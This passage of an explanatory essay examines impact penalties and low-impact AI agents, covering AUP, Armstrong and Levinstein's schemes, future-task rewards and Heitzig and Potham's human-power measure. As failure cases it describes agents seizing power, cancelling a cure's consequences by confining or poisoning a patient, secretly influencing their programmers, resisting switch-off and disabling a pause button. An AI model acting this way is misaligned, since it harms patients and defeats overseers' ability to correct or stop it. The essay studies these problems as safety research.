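Developers also give their models written instructions to limit side effects. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says models should take special care over actions whose side effects the people in charge may not endorse, such as deleting files or sending emails. It says they should avoid effects that are hard to reverse, or seek confirmation first. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 calls for special caution about potentially destructive actions. It says the moment before such an action is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Because waiting for people can take a long time, it also encourages the model to find ways to keep working usefully in the meantime.

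These rules serve the same two aims as an impact penalty but have no baseline or λ. They rely on the model to judge what people would endorse, which makes them closer to treating the reward as evidence of the designers' wishes. A model that judges this well could distinguish a wanted repair from an unwanted one, which AUP cannot do. But the rules restrain an agent only if training has made the model follow them, including in situations the training didn't cover.

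In the grid worlds, the agents were simple enough to find nearly the best plan for whatever formula the team gave them, so a better formula led directly to better behaviour. A large neural network trained with an impact penalty doesn't necessarily adopt the formula as its goal. In their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues note that, for many training methods, a reward is better understood as strengthening whatever processes in the network led to it. A network that loses points for destructive commands may learn to avoid damage in general, or it may learn to avoid only the penalised commands. The two networks would look the same until some other command could do the damage.

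Turner and colleagues want people to be able to train an agent that makes a few paperclips and then stops, and they call their work a very small contribution to that goal. They caution that having a formula for weighing a task against lost options doesn't mean anyone knows how to train an AI to be motivated that way. They consider reliably instilling any chosen motivation the top technical challenge in AI alignment.

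## Tasks whose intended result is a large change

People want help with tasks such as curing diseases and ending poverty, where the goal is a large change. The premise that acceptable ways of doing a task change little is false for these tasks, though it holds for making a few paperclips and then stopping.

Suppose an agent has to rid a country of a disease. It can do nothing, offer everyone a cure, or seize power and force the cure on everyone. The forced cure earns slightly more reward because nobody can refuse it.

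| Plan | Reward | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Offer the cure | 0.9 | 100 |
| Seize power and force the cure | 1 | 120 |

Under the trade-off rule, the agent does nothing until the allowance k passes 100/0.9, or about 111. It then offers the cure until k passes 20/0.1, or 200, and above that it seizes power. The upper threshold is only 1.8 times the lower one, whereas in the factory example k could grow 135-fold between the point where the agent starts useful work and the point where it strips the town. If seizing power had an impact of 105, the agent would do it as soon as k passed 105 and would never offer the cure. A hard ceiling on impact would still work, but the designers would have to set it between 100 and 105.

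AUP would handle this particular disaster better because it measures the agent's own abilities. Seizing power increases those abilities enormously, while curing strangers may hardly affect them. But a drug that slowly poisoned the same strangers would hardly affect the agent's abilities either, so AUP can allow large harms as well as large benefits when they happen far from the agent.

Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that a safe setting necessarily exists, even for smaller tasks. News of a powerful AI's actions may affect economic policy and the later development of AI. If the AI can predict these effects, any visible action has a large impact, so it must either do nothing or have a large impact.

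### The cancelled cure

An agent that is allowed to produce a large result may still try to remove that result's consequences. In *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style entry on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a very capable AI that has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. After curing cancer, the AI acts to keep the number of people who die each year where it would have been without the cure. If 10 million people would have died of cancer, the AI has to arrange 10 million other deaths.

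The same reasoning applies to a single patient. Suppose the agent earns 1 point when the tumour is gone. A cured patient goes home, returns to work and perhaps has children. These are all changes from what would have happened without the agent, and together they might count as an impact of 10. If the agent removes the tumour and then keeps the patient unconscious in a locked room, few of these changes happen, and the impact might be only 2.

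| Plan | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure the patient | −9 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Cure the patient and cancel the consequences | −1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Curing the patient and then locking them away earns the same reward as an ordinary cure and has less impact, so it scores higher at every penalty strength above zero. A strong penalty makes the agent do nothing, and a weaker one makes it cure the patient and lock them away. The reward leaves out the patient's life after the cure, and the penalty gives the agent a reason to prevent that life.

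Penalising each action separately, as *Towards a New Impact Measure* does, blocks the simplest form of this cancellation, because locking the patient away would add to the total penalty. But the agent can still plan the cancellation in advance, for example by choosing a drug that removes the tumour and stops the patient's heart a month later. The patient would also have died without treatment, so if impact is measured over a long enough period, this drug causes less change than one that only removes the tumour.

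The post suggests an additional penalty for any action that advances the agent's goal no more than doing nothing would. This would stop the agent from killing a stranger to balance the death rate, since that doesn't help remove the tumour. It wouldn't stop the agent from giving the lethal drug, which does remove the tumour. The post acknowledges that this penalty can fail when one action has several effects, and suggests following the plan that an agent without a penalty would choose until the plan's impact becomes too large. That doesn't determine which drug the agent gives, because an agent rewarded only for removing the tumour has no preference between the two.

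### Results, consequences and side effects

To avoid this behaviour, the agent would have to distinguish the result people asked for from the other effects of its actions. The tumour's disappearance is the result. The patient's return to work is a welcome consequence, and probably the reason anyone wanted the cure. Poisoning a river while manufacturing the drug is a true side effect. Other consequences are merely acceptable, such as Arbital's example of hospitals earning less after a cure for cancer. Nobody asked for that, but the agent shouldn't try to prevent it.

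A penalty that doesn't incorporate human values has no basis for these distinctions. Suppose one treatment raises a country's population by a million because fewer people die, and another does so by secretly disabling contraceptives. A measure based on population gives both the same penalty. A more detailed measure would distinguish the two treatments, but the difference alone doesn't establish that the second should be penalised more heavily. Someone has to specify that people want to live longer and to decide for themselves whether to have children.

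Arbital considers a possible way to avoid this, in which the agent ignores the consequences that most ways of doing the task share and counts only the unusual ones as impact. If an AI has to paint every car pink, for example, nearly any method will make people notice and gasp, so the agent would ignore that reaction. It would still count harm to bystanders, which only a few methods would cause, such as using paint made of self-replicating machines.

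This approach is promising for the paint example, but it needs a definition of "most" that covers every possible way of doing a task. It also goes wrong when the usual way is harmful. People who ask an AI to shut down a nuclear power plant want it to release as little radioactivity as possible, even if a typical shutdown would release more. If most ways of making a drug pollute a river, the agent would treat the pollution as part of the task.

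### Exempting the result

The designers could instead state what the agent is allowed to change. If they exempt only the tumour's disappearance, the agent still has a reason to cancel everything that follows from it. Exempting every consequence of the intended result would also exempt the spread of the self-replicating paint, which follows from the cars being painted. Arbital suggests a list of permitted consequences as a compromise. For a cancer cure, the list might include patients feeling healthier and more people being alive and using resources. That list might be short enough to write, but no short list would cover the effects of ending poverty, which would include changes in what people eat, where they live and whom they marry.

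Armstrong and Levinstein have a cleverer version that doesn't require a list. Suppose an AI recommends one share out of a thousand, and if the AI is off, a random device picks one. If the chosen share outperforms all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty then compares only worlds in which they make this announcement:

impact = the largest value, over all w, of |P(w | AI on, announcement) − P(w | AI off, announcement)|

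As before, w is a set of values for the long list of measurements. Without the announcement in the formula, making the owners rich would count as a large impact, because the random device succeeds only one time in a thousand. With the announcement, the penalty compares owners who got rich through the AI with owners who got rich by luck. Both groups buy houses and give money away, so the AI has no reason to stop them. If the AI crashed the market to make its share come first, the world would differ from one where the owners got rich by luck, and the penalty would apply.

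The same arrangement might work for a laboratory with a thousand candidate drugs, one of which cures a disease. The AI picks the drug, and the penalty compares the result with that of a lucky guess. The health of millions of people could then improve with almost no measured impact.

The method works only if the result could plausibly have happened anyway. Armstrong and Levinstein want the chance of success without the AI to be "not too low", because the worlds used for comparison should be fairly ordinary. A world where poverty ended by luck within a year would be so strange that similarity to it would be little evidence of safety. The method also ignores any harm that accompanies the result regardless of how it is achieved. If the only drug that works also poisons rivers, it does so whether or not the AI is involved. The designers therefore need to understand the result well enough to know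 that they want it.

### Splitting the task

The agent might instead cure a country one village at a time. Under the trade-off rule, it would still start at the same value of k. If it divides the cure into 100 equal parts, each part has a reward of 0.009 and an impact of 1, so the agent starts when k passes 1/0.009, which is again about 111.

Splitting the task helps if each part has its own ceiling. With a ceiling of 2, the agent is allowed to cure each village separately but not the whole country at once. Under the stepwise baseline, villages already cured don't count toward the ceiling for the next one.

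Harm can accumulate in the same way. If each village's clinic takes 1% of a river's original flow, 100 clinics will dry up the river, although each task's effect on it is small. Measuring impact against a baseline fixed at the start of the project would count the loss of the river, but it would also count every cured village as a deviation, so the agent would again have a reason to cancel the cures.

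People can inspect the river between tasks, which is an advantage over giving the agent the whole project. Arbital also describes "abortable" plans, in which stopping halfway and carrying out a prepared clean-up would leave little overall impact. For example, an AI that used self-replicating machines would give each one a self-destruct mechanism. Such plans make inspection more useful because people can act on what they find. They work less well for a cure, since nobody would want to take it away from the villages that already have it.

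The agent must also not plan across tasks. If it tries to keep its impact low over a whole series of tasks, it may influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact. Arbital gives the example of an agent that secretly sets up a weather-control system during one task so that its actions in the next will disturb the weather less. Treating each task as entirely separate removes this motive, but then no agent is responsible for limiting the total impact.

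### Advice instead of action

An AI could design the drug and leave people to test, make and distribute it. Those people would then decide whether to make the large change, and they know things about human values that aren't built into the penalty.

How well this works depends on whether the penalty counts what people do with the advice. If it does, the AI has a reason to send a useless design, because a good one would have an enormous impact. Otherwise the AI can send a useful design, but nothing in the penalty makes that design safe. Armstrong and Levinstein exempt the message by having the penalty compare worlds in which people receive the same message, whether from the AI or from a device that produces messages at random. This discourages the AI from influencing the world in other ways, such as by copying itself to another computer, but they warn that the message itself can still be very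 dangerous.

Safety then depends on how well people can check the design. Arbital suggests using the impact measure to help them. The AI would list the large effects of a plan in order of size, and people would decide which to allow. In this role the measure must not miss a large change, but it doesn't have to separate good changes from bad ones.

In the comments on *Low impact*, a critic argues that the AI could learn directly which changes people would object to. If it can recognise big changes, it could use size as a clue. For example, if 1% of big changes matter to people, it could at least give each one a 1% chance of mattering, and it would do better with more experience. The critic doubts that anyone will find a neat definition of low impact, and thinks learning has a better track record than working things out by hand.

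Yudkowsky replies that people have limited time for checking. He imagines a team of ten, each of whom can do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day. With 440 checks in total, nobody would look at a dangerous effect that is 1,000th on the list that day. He also worries that a learned notion of impact could fail on plans unlike those it was trained on, and would prefer one that people understand.

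For a new drug, the critic's approach seems reasonable, since laboratories and clinical trials already test drugs whose effects nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky's worry applies more strongly to a plan to reorganise a country's economy, because people can't expect a small trial to show what would happen to everyone.

### Two agents and an asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein propose combining two low-impact agents to produce a large effect. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people want to deflect it with a laser. A single low-impact AI wouldn't help, because saving the Earth is a very large change.

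They therefore build two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice is meant to supply the correct horizontal coordinate for the laser, and Bob the vertical one. Each is almost certain to be switched on, but each one's objective covers only the unlikely case in which the other is off.

If Bob is off, the laser will miss no matter what Alice does. She can therefore supply the correct coordinate and earn her reward with almost no impact in that case, which is the only one she cares about. Bob reasons the same way. In fact both are on, so the laser hits the asteroid. If Alice tried to escape from her computer or hide something dangerous in her answer, that would have an impact even with Bob off, so she would lose points.

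The scheme fails if the two agents can observe each other. If a robot, Alice, sees another robot, Bob, moving around, she must act as if he were off despite evidence that he is on. Armstrong and Levinstein expect her to invent complicated explanations for what she sees, and think her behaviour would become undefined. The scheme therefore suits short answers from isolated machines much better than a long project such as ending poverty.

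Armstrong and Levinstein consider having Alice write a general description of low impact for the case in which Bob is off, and giving it to another agent that works in the outside world. But many descriptions would fit that case, including "Do nothing if Bob is off, and start a nuclear war if he is on," which is low impact when Bob is off. People can see that this rule is artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to exclude all such rules.

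Even when both agents work as intended, neither has any reason to consider what a successful shot will do. Suppose the designers ask for the coordinates of the asteroid's centre, and a hit there breaks it into pieces that land on several cities. This happens only if both coordinates are correct, and neither agent considers that case. The penalty prevents Alice and Bob from doing extra harm on their own, but it does not protect against a mistake in the task itself. The designers must specify the large change correctly, although designers usually build low-impact agents because they may not be able to specify a task correctly.

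Arbital describes a similar pair of agents that goes wrong. Two AIs share a job, and if either stops, the other will finish it alone. Each compares acting with doing nothing, finds that the outcome would be almost the same, and concludes that it has almost no impact, even though together they may have an enormous one. Their effects combine by accident, whereas people arranged for Alice's and Bob's to combine.

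### Which future tasks count

The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues, which rewards an agent for remaining able to do what people might want next, makes the choice of what to preserve explicit. In a world without chance, the credit for one task is

credit = γ^n

where n is the number of steps the task would take from the agent's present situation or from the baseline, whichever is longer. If the task is impossible from either, the credit is zero. The agent's extra reward is the average credit multiplied by a weight.

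Suppose a patient will die without treatment, γ is 0.9, and the two possible future tasks are playing chess with the patient and using the patient's empty bed.

| Future task | Steps if untreated | Steps if cured | Credit if untreated | Credit if cured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play chess with the patient | Impossible | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the empty bed | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

The agent gains nothing from making chess possible, and it loses credit because the bed is occupied. It could recover that credit by undoing the cure. If the designers count only the chess game, the agent loses no credit for the cure. The choice of future tasks therefore determines which effects the agent tries to keep. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues counted every possible state of the world equally, which would include states where the patient is dead. They suggest learning a better selection from human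 feedback.

The future-task method can allow intended changes that are irreversible. In one grid world, an agent has to collect two coins, which then disappear for good, and two boxes stand in the way. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the starting state loses that reward as soon as it takes a coin, so it has no reason to protect the boxes and pushes both to where they can't be moved. The future-task agent collected both coins and kept both boxes movable. In a larger version with three coins and three boxes, an approximate form of the method made about one box per episode immovable on average, compared with three for an agent without it. For each agent, the researchers chose the largest weight on future tasks that still let it complete its current task, or nearly so. Checking whether the agent had completed its task was easy in a game, but would be harder for a plan to end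 poverty.

Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward to stop the agent from undoing its own work. They argue that designers can reasonably be expected to say which effects belong to the task. The agent would earn a point for every step the patient is alive, instead of one point when it cures the patient. The same change would protect the rescued vase on the conveyor belt.

Lindner and colleagues object that a continuing reward large enough to prevent the reversal may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects. The reward also gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, since the agent keeps receiving it after the task is done. And some tasks have no finished state to reward. It is clear whether a patient is alive, for example, but poverty can fall for decades without a clear point at which it ends.

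### Protecting people's options

The measures described so far mostly concern the agent's own options or the state of the world. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an agent that tries to increase what people can do. It doesn't try to find out what anyone currently wants. It considers a wide range of goals a person might have, and calculates

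a person's power = log₂ of the sum, over possible goals, of (chance of reaching the goal)²

The chance of reaching a goal counts for less if the goal takes longer to reach. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of 1 bit, and someone who can choose among eight has 3 bits. Squaring the chances favours reliable options, so someone who can reach any of four goals with a chance of only one half, because each choice is a coin toss between two outcomes, has a power of 0.

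On this measure, a cure that gives a patient eight reliable options instead of two is an improvement of 2 bits. The agent has no reason to lock the patient away afterwards, because that would remove those options. It would also usually have a reason to reduce poverty, since people with more money can do more things.

The choice of how to add up different people's power matters a great deal for large projects. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, use

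total power = −log₂ of the sum, over people, of 2^(−ξ × power)

where ξ controls how strongly the agent protects those with the least power. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each. The sum is 0.5 + 0.5, or 1. If the agent takes away one person's last choice, that person alone contributes 1 to the sum, so no gain for the other can make up for it. With three people, however, the sum starts at 1.5. The agent could take away one person's last choice, give the other two enormous power, and bring the sum down to just above 1, which counts as an improvement. To protect one person's last choice against the gains of a million others, ξ would have to be about 20. The designers don't need to know what each person wants, but they do have to decide how much one person may lose for the benefit of others.

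In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a person and part of the grid. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The robot clearly did good without a reward for that specific task, though the world contained only one person. Heitzig and Potham say that tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings are still crucially needed.

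Heitzig and Potham also expect some troubling behaviour. A robot that helps people a great deal would usually prevent anyone from destroying it, because people would then permanently lose its help, and it might disable its pause button. It might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. If it did research and people could understand only part of the results, it might gain more power than they did. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this behaviour is undesirable, because the robot would do these things only where they increased people's power by its own measure. But that measure could be wrong, and the error would be harder to correct if the robot prevented its own shutdown.

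An agent that increases human power as much as it can is no longer a low-impact agent. Heitzig and Potham have their agent favour better actions without always choosing the best, partly because their measure may miss some important aspect of power. They mention using the measure as a constraint instead, so that an agent could pursue another goal as long as people's power didn't fall below its starting level. They didn't analyse this version, and they warn that sometimes no plan may satisfy the constraint. This version seems closer to what the designers of a low-impact agent want, because it would allow the offered cure and probably forbid seizing power. It would still miss benefits that have little to do with options, such as relieving a dying patient's pain.

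### One large task or many small ones

These difficulties support the view that low-impact agents are useful mainly for bounded tasks, where people can say in advance what should change and when the work is finished. Anyone who relies on such agents must assume that the most important jobs are bounded, or that people can do the unbounded ones safely by other means.

Even a limited task can raise the problem of large consequences, as Yudkowsky's plans for low-impact agents show. Arbital discusses using such an agent for one limited act that makes a catastrophe from some other AI less likely. If the act succeeds, it affects the whole future. An agent that counted this effect as impact would prefer a version of the act that was unlikely to work, so the designers would still have to exempt the consequence they cared about most.

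Many bounded tasks could still achieve a great deal together. If each task cures 100 people, 10,000 tasks cure a million. *Towards a New Impact Measure* predicts that, under the penalty, an agent with a correct goal will do things that are "smaller, but still good". It also suggests that a more capable agent could achieve more within the same limit on impact by using its resources more efficiently.

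This view assumes that large problems divide into parts that are useful separately, which is true of treating patients but less clearly of reforming a government. It also assumes that each task does some good even though the reward is wrong. The same post warns that an agent with a bad goal and a safe impact measure may do small bad things instead of big ones. If 10,000 agents share one flawed reward, they will probably repeat the same mistake. For example, if the reward leads each agent to prescribe slightly too many antibiotics, the effect in one village is negligible, but the combined effect across 10,000 villages could make the antibiotics useless.

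Armstrong and Levinstein recognised that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large combined impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and output of the others, but they call this a patch and don't claim that it removes every such problem. Indifference wouldn't help with the antibiotics, because each agent can overprescribe without knowing about the others. Someone would have to add up the prescriptions from all the villages and be able to stop the agents before resistance spread.
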